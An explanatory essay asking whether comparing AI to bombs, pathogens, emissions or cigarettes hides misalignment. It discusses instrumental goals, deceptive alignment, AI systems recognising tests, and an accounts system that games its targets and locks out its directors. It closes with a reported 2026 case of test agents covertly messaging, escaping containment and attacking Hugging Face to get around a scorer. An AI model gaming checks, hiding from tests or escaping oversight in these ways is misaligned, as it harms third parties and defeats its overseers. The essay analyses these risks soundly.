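# Do analogies with bombs, pathogens, emissions and cigarettes hide the problem of AI misalignment?

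## What does it mean to compare AI to a bomb, a virus, emissions or cigarettes?

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with a danger that the public already knows. For example, on 30 May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...".

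The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology also signed, but the leaders of Meta did not.

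The Center for AI Safety kept the sentence short on purpose. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that 22 words could unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks or remedies, and that a long list of proposed interventions would have diluted the message. The center wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show people how many experts took them seriously. ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* quotes an email in which Hendrycks wrote that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

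The signatories did not explain how an AI system would cause extinction, and Roose wrote at the time that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen". Critics of the comparison think this gap matters. Somebody has to launch a nuclear missile, whereas many alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, worry about a system that itself works towards an outcome nobody wanted. The critics argue that comparisons with bombs and diseases hide this possibility.

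### Four comparisons

Analysts have compared AI to electricity, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but most often to nuclear weapons, according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (September 2026). In an interview on 15 September 2026, published in The Straits Times as *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, Bengio called AI "an international challenge, a bit like nuclear weapons are an international challenge".

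Hendrycks compared AI to pandemics in the Center for AI Safety's release when the statement came out in May 2023. He said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that it was not too early to build institutions so that AI would not catch people off guard in the same way.

Comparisons between AI and tobacco are usually about how the tobacco companies behaved. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (17 April 2026) describes a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where cigarette executives decided to answer unwelcome science by calling for more research. Part of his point is that the two industries differ, because the cigarette makers sowed doubt about a harm, while AI companies, he argues, flood the debate with potential future harms.

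ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* uses climate change in a similar way, recalling a fossil fuel producer whose public statements contradicted its own internal projections. Here too the comparison is between industries. Saying that an AI system does harm the way carbon dioxide does would be a further claim.

These four comparisons are *hazard analogies*, meaning they compare AI to a hazard. A *hazard* is a thing or process that can cause harm but does not choose actions to reach an outcome.

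### How bad, how to govern, how it happens

An analogy can serve at least three purposes in an argument about AI. It can convey how bad the harm could be, suggest how to govern the technology, or explain how the harm would come about. Much of the disagreement over hazard analogies comes from confusing these purposes.

The 2023 statement was mainly an attempt to convey severity, but even that use of the comparison has opponents. *Today's AI Threat*, a reply from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, objects that launched nuclear weapons do extreme damage at once, and that equating AI with them encourages all-or-nothing thinking. It offers nuclear winter as a better comparison. This disagreement is about the size and speed of the harm.

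The nuclear comparison has had most of its practical influence on proposals for governing AI. In the week before the statement, as Roose reported, Altman and two other OpenAI executives proposed an international safety body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept one reason for looking to nuclear policy, which is that governments can try to control the enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb and the scarce chips needed for an advanced AI model. Otherwise, they find more differences than similarities. They would also draw on other fields, for instance by borrowing from the risk assessments for gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger abilities.

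None of this requires the two dangers to work the same way. Inspectors can count chips whether the harm comes from a terrorist or from the system itself. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September 2026, Bengio asked for licences like those in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, whose failures have little in common.

The dispute is chiefly about explanation, meaning what a listener comes to believe about how the harm would happen. In War on the Rocks, the harm "occurs downstream when individuals use deployed models for malicious ends at scale". Kluth's September 2026 column, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, borrows J. Robert Oppenheimer's image of the United States and the Soviet Union as two scorpions in a bottle. In the column, the scorpions are rival AI companies, or the United States and China, so the danger lies in a race between people,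 although the column also mentions AI agents that attack other systems autonomously.

Klyman and Piliero's list of differences is more telling, because they were looking for places where the nuclear analogy fails. They found ten features that AI has and the bomb lacks, including that AI is general purpose, decentralised, often openly available, led by the private sector and becoming much cheaper, and that it "can resemble human intelligence". The list does not include the possibility that an AI system might pursue goals of its own. This is the kind of omission that the critics have in mind, although one article from 2024 proves little about readers in general.

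A speaker can use the nuclear comparison to discuss governance and still hold a different view of how AI would cause harm, as Bengio does. The Straits Times reports that he named autonomous action by AI systems as the central threat in the same interview in which he compared AI to nuclear weapons. In his speech to the Security Council, he listed catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as separate dangers. It is less clear whether audiences separate the comparison from the view of how harm would arise.

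### An AI system that runs the accounts

One small example can explain the few terms needed to follow the critics' argument. Suppose a company hands its accounts to an AI system, which pays suppliers, chases late invoices and reports to the directors each month.

An *agent* is a system that selects actions because they bring about some outcome, and changes them when circumstances change. It need not be conscious. An accounts system is an agent in this sense if it emails a customer about a late invoice, gets no answer, and then tries the customer's finance department because that is likelier to get the invoice paid. A spreadsheet with a wrong tax formula may cost the company more than any late invoice, but it is a hazard rather than an agent, because it keeps producing the same wrong figure whatever happens around it.

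Some writers define "agent" more strictly. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent AI is a tool* says that an agent acts with forethought, and that the agent is the person who uses the AI system for their own purposes. Anyone who prefers that usage can call the accounts system a tool. The change of word doesn't affect the critics' argument, which depends on whether the system tries a second route when the first is blocked.

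Things can go wrong with the accounts in several ways:

- *Misuse* is harm that a person intends and brings about with an AI system. The finance manager tells the system to set up a fictitious supplier and pay its invoices into his own bank account.
- An *accident* is harm that nobody intends, through error, breakdown or carelessness. The system misreads a decimal point and pays a supplier ten times too much, or an employee forgets to renew its access to the bank and the wages go out late.
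- *Misalignment* is a system's pursuit of goals, or of means to a goal, that its developers and users did not want. The directors ask for a month-end cash balance above a certain level. The system holds back payments to small suppliers until the first of the next month. When a clerk forbids this, it borrows on the company's credit line on the 30th and repays the money two days later. Nobody asked for either manoeuvre, and every part of the software works.
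- *Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The directors decide to switch the system off and discover that it has changed the bank passwords and that they have no way to get back in.

Loss of control is an outcome that can have different causes. A dishonest manager or a technical failure could lock a company's directors out. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Logan Graham, who heads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests its models, said that an autonomous AI system that might one day build a business could also do something unexpected, such as locking the owners out of it. Hendrycks has pointed to a slower way to lose control. His list of dangers, reported by Bova (2023) in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*, includes not only AI-made bioweapons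 and misinformation but also a growing dependence on AI that would undermine the idea of simply shutting the systems down.

Separating misalignment from the other problems matters in practice because it needs a different fix. Dismissing the finance manager stops the fraud, and correcting the decimal point stops the overpayments. But if late payments are forbidden, the misaligned system turns to the credit line, because it is still aiming at the same figure. The FAQ page *Isn’t AI just a tool like any other?* attributes the difference to who does the optimising. The user of an ordinary tool does it and can adjust the work along the way, whereas a system that does its own optimising may follow its instructions literally and produce results that nobody wanted.

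Amodei made much the same distinction when he told CBS News that AI is "gonna go wrong on its own" and that criminals and hostile states will also misuse it. Some people would class the first as an accident because nobody intends the harm, but others disagree.

### The argument in steps

With these terms the case against hazard analogies takes four steps.

1. A bomb, a virus, carbon emissions and a cigarette contain no system that pursues a goal. *This is a conceptual claim.*
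2. People who hear AI compared with one of these carry over the structure of the familiar case as well as its scale. *This needs evidence.*
3. They therefore look for a wielder, meaning somebody who used, released or sold the thing, or else for a fault that let it do damage. *This needs evidence.*
4. They therefore miss misalignment, which requires neither a wielder nor a fault. *That it requires neither is conceptual and follows from the definitions. That people miss it needs evidence.*

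The opening claim that none of these four things has goals is fairly safe, with two qualifications. Viruses do change, and natural selection can make them better at spreading, but no virus picks a mutation because it will defeat a vaccine. All four cases also involve people with goals, such as generals, oil executives and cigarette makers, so the critics can fairly say only that the thing doing the damage has none. The involvement of these people helps the critics' argument, because a listener looking for a purpose behind the harm will already find a human with one.

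Whether listeners carry over that much is a question for psychology. Carrying features over in this way is usually called *mapping*, which means matching parts and relations in the familiar case to those in the new one. People often map very little. When they hear a debt compared to a mountain, they map only the size. A reader of the 2023 statement may likewise have taken away only that the danger is very large, which is roughly what Hendrycks hoped for.

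Examples from commentators also cannot show whether these analogies hide misalignment. An author who compares AI with the bomb and then writes only about malicious users may have got that focus from the analogy, or may equally have already thought of AI as a tool and chosen the comparison for that reason. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing people who encountered the analogy with similar people who did not.

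The last step also assumes that nothing else the audience hears makes up for what the analogy leaves out. This was doubtful even in 2023. Two months before the statement, as Roose recalled, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers had signed an open letter about a race to build "ever more powerful digital minds", a phrase unlikely to bring a bomb to mind. It is more doubtful now. The Straits Times article that carried Bengio's nuclear comparison also described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, without authorisation in July 2026. Anyone who read to the end saw both the comparison and an example of AI systems acting on their own.

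One can also accept every step of the critics' argument and doubt that much follows from it. "AI needs no ambitions of its own to cause major harm", the columnist in ITWeb writes; an unreliable system with access, authority and too little oversight can be enough. This would be like the company's misread decimal point, on a far larger scale. The columnist's point is correct and compatible with everything the critics claim. But if misuse and accidents make up nearly all of the danger, an audience that overlooks misalignment loses little. The complaint against hazard analogies therefore also depends on the premise that systems pursuing unwanted goals are a substantial part of the risk.

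## What can a system with goals do that a hazard cannot?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) distinguishes the AI risk that worries him from other technological disasters. If people lost control of a capable AI system whose goals conflicted with theirs, he argues, the system would work against their attempts to stop it. A plane crash or reactor meltdown may do severe damage, but that damage "remains passive". Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it does not act to prevent the cleanup.

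Carlsmith's idea of an agent is slightly narrower, because the system must also make plans "on the basis of models of the world". A system counts as an agent in this sense if people can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it has a goal and some model of its surroundings, even if nobody finds a written goal inside it.

By this standard AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is an agent, even though it models only the board. A thermostat and a forest fire are not agents. Fires meet many proposed definitions of agency, because they bring about much the same result in very different forests. They fail this one because embers blow across a firebreak whether or not there is anything to burn on the other side.

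### Responding to safeguards

Suppose a building has two exits, A and B, and one guard. He stops 95% of attempts at the exit he watches and none at the other. Something inside tries to get out once a day.

If the problem is a leak, the slope of the floor determines where the liquid goes. It runs to exit A 90% of the time and to exit B 10% of the time, wherever the guard stands. If he guards A, the liquid gets past him 4.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.05) and escapes through B 10% of the time, for a total of 14.5%. If he guards B, it escapes 90.5% of the time. He should guard A every day, and a year of records would support that decision.

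Now suppose the building contains an agent that aims to get out and can see the guard. It escapes every time, leaving by B while the guard stands at A, and by A if he is moved permanently to B. The records no longer help, because the 90% was due to the floor, whereas the agent chooses its exit based on where the guard is.

He does better if he picks an exit at random each morning and the agent cannot see which. Whichever exit the agent tries, it meets him half the time, so it escapes with a probability of 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1, or 52.5%.

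| Where the guard stands | Leak escapes | Agent escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Always at A, in view | 14.5% | 100% |
| Always at B, in view | 90.5% | 100% |
| At random, out of view | 52.5% | 52.5% |

The best defence against the leak is therefore as bad as any defence can be against the agent. Randomising lets the leak out far more often than standing at A would, so a guard who doesn't know whether he faces a leak or an agent cannot treat it as the safe choice. Compromise does not help much either. If he stands at A nine days in ten, mainly to stop the leak, an agent that has learned his habits but cannot see him takes B and escapes 90.5% of the time. A second guard would cut the escape rate to 5% for both the leak and the agent. Some safeguards work against both hazards and agents, and the distinction matters most when there are too few guards to cover every exit.

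### Fixed probabilities against an adaptive opponent

Risk analysts ran into the same difficulty with terrorism. By 2008 several methods for deciding which American infrastructure to protect relied on one formula:

**Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence**

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. For a natural hazard, an analyst can often estimate the three numbers separately. Say a town has a 2% chance of a dangerous flood each year, its flood wall has a 50% chance of failing in one, and a failure would kill 1,000 people. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 10 lives a year. A stronger wall that fails 10% of the time cuts the loss to 2 lives a year, because the wall has no effect on how often the river rises.

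A stronger wall around a terrorist target does affect how often terrorists attack it, and may send them somewhere else. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula ignores such correlations between its terms and that its scores are a poor guide to spending a defence budget. His more basic objection was that analysts were estimating the probability of an intelligent opponent's actions directly, instead of modelling how the opponent uses the information it has to pursue its goals. He recommended two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence with those responses in mind. The random guard is a small example. The threat at exit B was 10% when the problem was a leak, but with an agent that can see him it is either zero or 100%, depending on where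 he stands, so he has no fixed number to put into the formula.

Unlike an earthquake, an opponent can change its plans in response to a risk estimate. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who knows the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they may be too unlikely to succeed, and carries out the third. The two attacks that the experts thought most likely therefore have no chance of happening. A less confident attacker might instead choose the attack the experts rated most likely to succeed, and then their ranking would prove correct even if they had made it at random.

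In its first bioterrorism risk assessment, in 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security nevertheless treated terrorists' choices as chance events, much like earthquakes. The assessment ranked 28 pathogens, one of them engineered. Dozens of experts estimated the probability of steps such as choosing a target, choosing a pathogen and obtaining it. A computer model then combined their estimates in an 18-stage event tree, a branching diagram of possible events. At the department's request, the National Research Council published an independent review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008).

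The reviewing committee wrote in its National Academies volume that the assessment "does not properly model intelligent adversaries". Event trees come from the study of engineering failures and random hazards. The experts' probabilities for the terrorists' decisions did not depend on how much damage each decision would do, although damage is presumably what terrorists care about. An appendix to the volume proposed models in which attackers observe any large defensive investment and react to it.

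*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), a commentary by five members of the committee, illustrates the committee's case by applying the department's method to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have assigned small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as a target and planes as a weapon, and multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant. This example is weaker than it seems, because an event tree adds up many unlikely scenarios and the total can still be large. The stronger objection is that al-Qaeda looked for a combination of target and weapon that would serve its aims, rather than choosing at random, and different defences might have led it to a different combination.

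Besides the modelling of terrorists, the committee criticised mathematical errors and needless complexity. Analysts can accept these criticisms and still use the three terms. Two years later, the National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequences a "philosophically suitable framework". That wording allows the threat to change whenever the defences do.

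In some hazard analogies, such as bioterrorism, the adaptive opponent is the person using the hazard. Anthrax has the same properties in a natural outbreak and in an attack, and the attack needs a different analysis only because a person decides where to release it. In a case of misalignment, the technology itself would make such decisions.

### Looking for other routes

A dammed river also takes a new course, but engineers can predict it from the shape of the land, because water runs downhill wherever that leads. To predict what an agent will do when blocked, they would need to know its goal and what it has found out. The company's accounts system, for example, switched from paying bills late to drawing on the credit line because both raised the month-end cash balance.

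Brown and Cox give an example in which the attacker's ability to investigate changes the right defence. The attacker can strike one of two ports, with a 60% chance of success at the first and a 30% chance at the second. A successful attack on an undefended port would kill a million people. The defender can either protect one port heavily, which would reduce the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which would reduce the deaths at either to 200,000.

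If the attacker has to choose based on the initial odds, he attacks the first port. Protecting it heavily saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000), while protecting both ports lightly saves 480,000 (0.6 × 800,000), so the defender should put everything into the first port.

Suppose instead that the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on the first port would succeed. There is a 60% chance that it would, and then he attacks it. Otherwise he attacks the second port, where he has a 30% chance of success. Heavy protection of the first port still saves 540,000 lives on average, but light protection of both now saves 576,000, because it also saves lives when he switches to the second port (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 96,000 on average). The defender should now divide the budget, even though the ports and the initial odds are the same as before.

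A defender often won't know what the attacker can investigate. Brown and Cox recommend considering every attack probability consistent with what the defender does know, and choosing the defence with the least bad worst result. For an AI system, the equivalent would be for developers to assume that it may know about routes they have not thought of, and to avoid relying on a single barrier across the most likely route.

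Having goals can also make a system easier to influence. If the attacker can investigate both ports, there is a 28% chance (0.4 × 0.7) that he finds neither attack would work and gives up. Brown and Cox conclude that a defender can sometimes reduce the threat by revealing credible information about countermeasures, which would not stop a pipe from bursting. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a contractor who wants money for himself. The employer pays him for the work, keeps him away from the company's bank account and relies on the law to discourage theft. Developers could manage an AI system's options and incentives similarly, although Carlsmith adds that this works only while security and monitoring keep pace with the system's abilities.

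### Instrumental goals

An *instrumental goal* is something pursued because it helps with many other goals. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments about catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, gives the example of an AI system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money would help the system do this, even though nothing in mathematics calls for it, because it would pay for research assistants or for computers to search through possible proofs.

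Carlsmith lists several instrumental goals that earlier writers identified, including staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's abilities and acquiring resources. A system whose goal is to prove theorems can't achieve it if it is switched off or retrained to write poetry. A system can therefore act as if it had an interest in money or survival even if its developer never gave it one. Hazards have no instrumental goals, so although a fire grows faster with more fuel, it doesn't gather wood in advance.

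In a modest example, OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but rewarded neither team for touching the objects. The hiders learned to wall themselves in with blocks, and the seekers learned to get in with a ramp. The hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it in their room, although they had no direct use for it. Carlsmith cautions that it is unclear how much planning the players did. The researchers also seem to have built the game to see whether players would learn to use tools, so nothing in the training discouraged them from seizing objects.

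*Instrumental convergence* is the expectation that capable agents with very different aims will pursue similar means. Carlsmith treats it as an empirical claim that could turn out false, and ties it to three conditions. The system must be planning towards a goal that its designers did not want, power must help with that goal, and the system must understand the world well enough to recognise that power would help. He defines power as whatever helps many kinds of agent with many kinds of objective.

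A misaligned system does not necessarily seek power or resist human control. Carlsmith describes one whose designers want it to send electricity to towns A and B, but a problem with its goals makes it supply only town A during certain storms. This could seriously harm town B. However, the system does not break into other computers to improve its calculations or resist when engineers take over the grid, so Carlsmith considers it much less dangerous than a system that seeks power.

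Critics have questioned instrumental convergence. Bales and colleagues report that Goertzel suspects the idea seems plausible only because people imagine AI systems as human. Gallow concludes that the idea is right about only some of the proposed instrumental goals. Salib argues that a system might refuse to improve itself because it could not be sure of controlling its improved successor's goals. His objection counts against self-improvement as an instrumental goal but relies on another such goal, since the system would be refusing in order to protect its present goals.

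Another common objection is that most people do not spend their lives pursuing power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how hard power is to get. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because the effort would probably be wasted, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. If he is right, a system's restraint while power is hard to get would be weak evidence of what it would do once power became easy to get.

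The objection that seems hardest to answer in the abstract is about which goals AI systems will have. Bales and colleagues note that designers' intentions, training and technical limits will all constrain those goals, so a claim about most possible goals may not apply to the goals these systems have. Drexler argues that developers can and should build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense. Carlsmith himself allows that training might stop a system from considering plans that involve seeking power, though he thinks this would be "a delicate dance" for a system that understands how useful power would be.

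### Behaving differently when tested

Engineers learned to build safe aircraft partly by testing them and studying the crashes. Carlsmith points out that planes, rockets and nuclear plants, however dangerous, never try to look safer than they are. A capable AI system with an unwanted goal could have a reason to look safe during testing. If it passes, its developers will deploy it, and it will have more opportunity to pursue the goal, but if it fails, they may change the goal. Bales and colleagues use the term *deceptive alignment* for systems that appear safe during development and become dangerous in use.

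This possibility undermines a standard way of estimating failure rates from tests. If a machine failed 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. An engineer who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. With 3,000 trials and no failures, the limit would fall to about 0.1%.

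The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A system that recognises every test and behaves well during it would pass all 300 trials, or 3,000, even if it misbehaved in 20% of real uses. More tests of the same kind would make the engineer more confident, but the system would be no safer.

Tests also become much less informative when the system recognises only some of them. If it recognises nine out of ten, only about 30 of the 300 trials provide any information about how it behaves in use, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 10%. An engineer who does not know what share of the tests the system recognised cannot calculate a limit.

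Aircraft tests can mislead too. A manufacturer might test a plane only in dry air and sell it to an airline that flies through ice. Ice can be present whether or not anyone is testing, so engineers who think of it can add it to the tests. With an agent, the difference that changes its behaviour may be that one situation is a test and the other is real use. Carlsmith argues that developers would struggle to remove this difference completely, because deploying a system gives it more influence over the world, and a sufficiently sophisticated system might notice.

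In one set of experiments, though, simulated organisms evolved to behave differently under test without any planning. The computer scientist Charles Ofria, whose work Carlsmith cites, wanted to limit how fast the organisms reproduced. After each mutation he measured the new organism's rate in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing in the test environment, and so survived. When Ofria varied the test to make it harder to recognise, they evolved a way of passing some of the time.

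None of these organisms had a goal. Ofria's test removed those that failed it and left the ones that happened to behave differently when tested. Behaving differently under test therefore does not prove that something is an agent, since a hazard that evolves can do the same. Carlsmith accordingly calls pathogens a closer analogy than nuclear contamination, although he thinks they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence.

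Carlsmith himself uses a virus to explain how much damage a mistake could do, and a hazard analogy works well for that purpose. A crashed plane does limited damage, and engineers can learn from it before they build the next one. An engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory becomes harder to contain as it spreads, and Carlsmith thinks the same would be true of a capable AI system that was gaining power and perhaps copying itself.

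### From these properties to a catastrophe

Carlsmith builds these points into an argument with six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, plan towards goals and understand what they could gain from power over people.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
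4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. Some of this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

In April 2021 he put the probability of all six at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He describes the original figure as subjective and highly unstable, so it is better evidence of how seriously he takes the argument than of how large the risk is.

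The difference between an agent and a hazard matters most at the fifth step. Carlsmith finds it much harder to see how AI systems that do not seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by accident. The power they already have limits the harm they can do, and they would not resist when people tried to stop them. This reasoning does not cover every risk from AI. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists "catastrophic tools" separately from "competent non-aligned agents". In the tools argument, AI speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies and puts them within reach of more people. This argument does not require an AI system to have goals, so a comparison with bombs or pathogens suits it well.

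AI Impacts also records the counterargument that the case about agents seems to apply to corporations too. Corporations pursue goals, react to regulation, look for ways around it and accumulate resources, but they have not disempowered humanity. Carlsmith answers that human abilities limit a corporation and human values guide it, in ways that would not hold for an organisation made up entirely of AI systems. If he is right, goals are only part of what would make an AI system dangerous, and much depends on how its abilities compare with those of the people trying to control it.

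## Do today's AI systems pursue goals?

The critics' argument matters only to the extent that AI systems are, or will become, agents. Some already are in the broad sense of the word, such as a coding assistant that runs a program, reads the error message and tries a different fix. Researchers disagree about whether such systems ever pursue goals that nobody gave them, and about how easily people can keep them under control.

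### Tools, agents and simulators

The best-known defence of the tool view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They see AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they think this will not take technical breakthroughs or drastic policies. They reject treating it as something like a separate species. Their word "normal" leaves room for very large effects, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet.

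Narayanan and Kapoor answer fears about misalignment by pointing to how organisations adopt technology. A company lets an AI system make important decisions only after it has worked reliably on less important ones, and a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail long before then. This is a good reply if the system is clumsy, but a weaker one if it is deceptively aligned, because it would then pass the early trials. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and they put more faith in defences around the system, such as monitoring, audits and limited permissions. In a companion guide published in September 2025, they added that a normal technology need not be mundane or predictable.

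Many arguments about AI safety start instead from a system that has its own goals and becomes more dangerous as its abilities grow. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes this view. In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), he describes AI agents that sought internet access as an early case of resource seeking, and expects later systems to seek energy, computing power or human helpers. He also thinks alignment is an engineering problem that people could solve, given enough time.

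A third view applies mainly to language models. Developers first train these models to predict text, and a model that predicts text well can continue the words of almost any character. Given the first half of a murder mystery, it may write a careful plan for destroying the evidence. The plan serves the murderer's goal, which disappears if the user supplies a cookery book instead. *Simulators vs Agents*, a series of posts written at the research programme AI Safety Camp in 2025, explains that on this view the goals of simulated characters can drive a model's behaviour even if the underlying model has no goals. A model might then behave safely only because it is simulating a character who behaves safely, and a different prompt might bring out a deceptive one.

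The series also points out that real systems mix all three, in proportions that depend on their training. After text prediction, developers usually train a model by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and they strengthen whatever behaviour earned a high score. This could turn a character's passing goal into a lasting tendency. If an AI accounts system changed the passwords and locked out a company's directors, they would not much care whether the model or a character it was simulating had done it. The engineers would care, because a new prompt might fix a problem with the character but not one with the model.

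### How experts divide

AI experts disagree about whether future systems will have goals. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 academics, engineers, safety researchers and graduate students. 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives, while 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

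The answers formed two clusters. In the one Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", people who expected tools without goals also tended to say that critics overstate catastrophic risks and that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. In the other, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people who expected drives to emerge also tended to say that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

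These labels combine two questions, whether a system has goals and whether people can control it. Respondents seem to have differed more about control than about goals. On a five-point scale, the average answers of safety researchers and academics were 0.36 points apart on whether drives for self-preservation will emerge, 0.52 apart on whether AIs will be tools without goals, and 1.64 apart on whether people can always turn the systems off. This comparison is fragile because the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only about seven of them answered, and because most of the safety researchers in the sample came through the fellowship that funded the survey.

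Field also asked how well people knew certain terms from AI safety. Among those who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 29% expected AI systems to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", which means ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew that term, 15% thought that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Only 21% of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well. Field's abstract says that only these respondents had heard of it, but the detailed figures show that at least 37% knew a little about it.

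Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it. That is possible, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety, and people could pick up both the vocabulary and the opinion from work or friends. Even if reading changes minds, it might do so through repetition rather than sound argument. People who know the vocabulary of astrology, for example, are probably more likely than others to believe in it. Field also found that the most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to attribute their worry to ignorance of how AI systems work.

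The correlation is also weak in places. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that critics overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Field also tested for cause and effect by randomly assigning people to read one of four passages, including a mainstream news article as a baseline. Opinions moved little whichever passage people read, but only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. About 10% of those invited took part, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

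### The attack on Hugging Face

The behavior of AI systems is better evidence than experts' expectations. The best-documented case began on 7 July 2026, when OpenAI resumed running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

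The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages and posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which reached parts of the company's live systems. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

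The agents had been trying to pass the test. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks without using the specified flaws. But they concluded from the test's published description that the automated scorer would reject answers obtained this way. The attack began as a search for ways around this check. OpenAI had never switched the check on, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

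The models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives investigators some evidence of why they acted. METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. The reasoning mentioned information about the scorer or access to it in 97 cases, solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89, and helping other agents in 21. Information about the scorer was the main motive in about 60% of cases.

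These figures are rough. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and sorting. They caught it making mistakes, and they could not rule out that it had misled them, because copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The number of agents on the message board is more reliable than the classification of motives.

### Containment, the task or the system

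One reading of the case is that containment failed. The agents could not have attacked anyone if the test environment had held, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. An OpenAI technical report from August 2026 supports this. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop it.

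Weak containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried to. On 5 and 6 July, after an earlier break-in to one of its internal services, OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and wiped the agents' messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July agents had found a new way to leave messages and were reaching the internet. The new agents did not remember the old routes, but OpenAI says it had trained the research model while agents were using the earlier message board, which may have taught the model to look for one.

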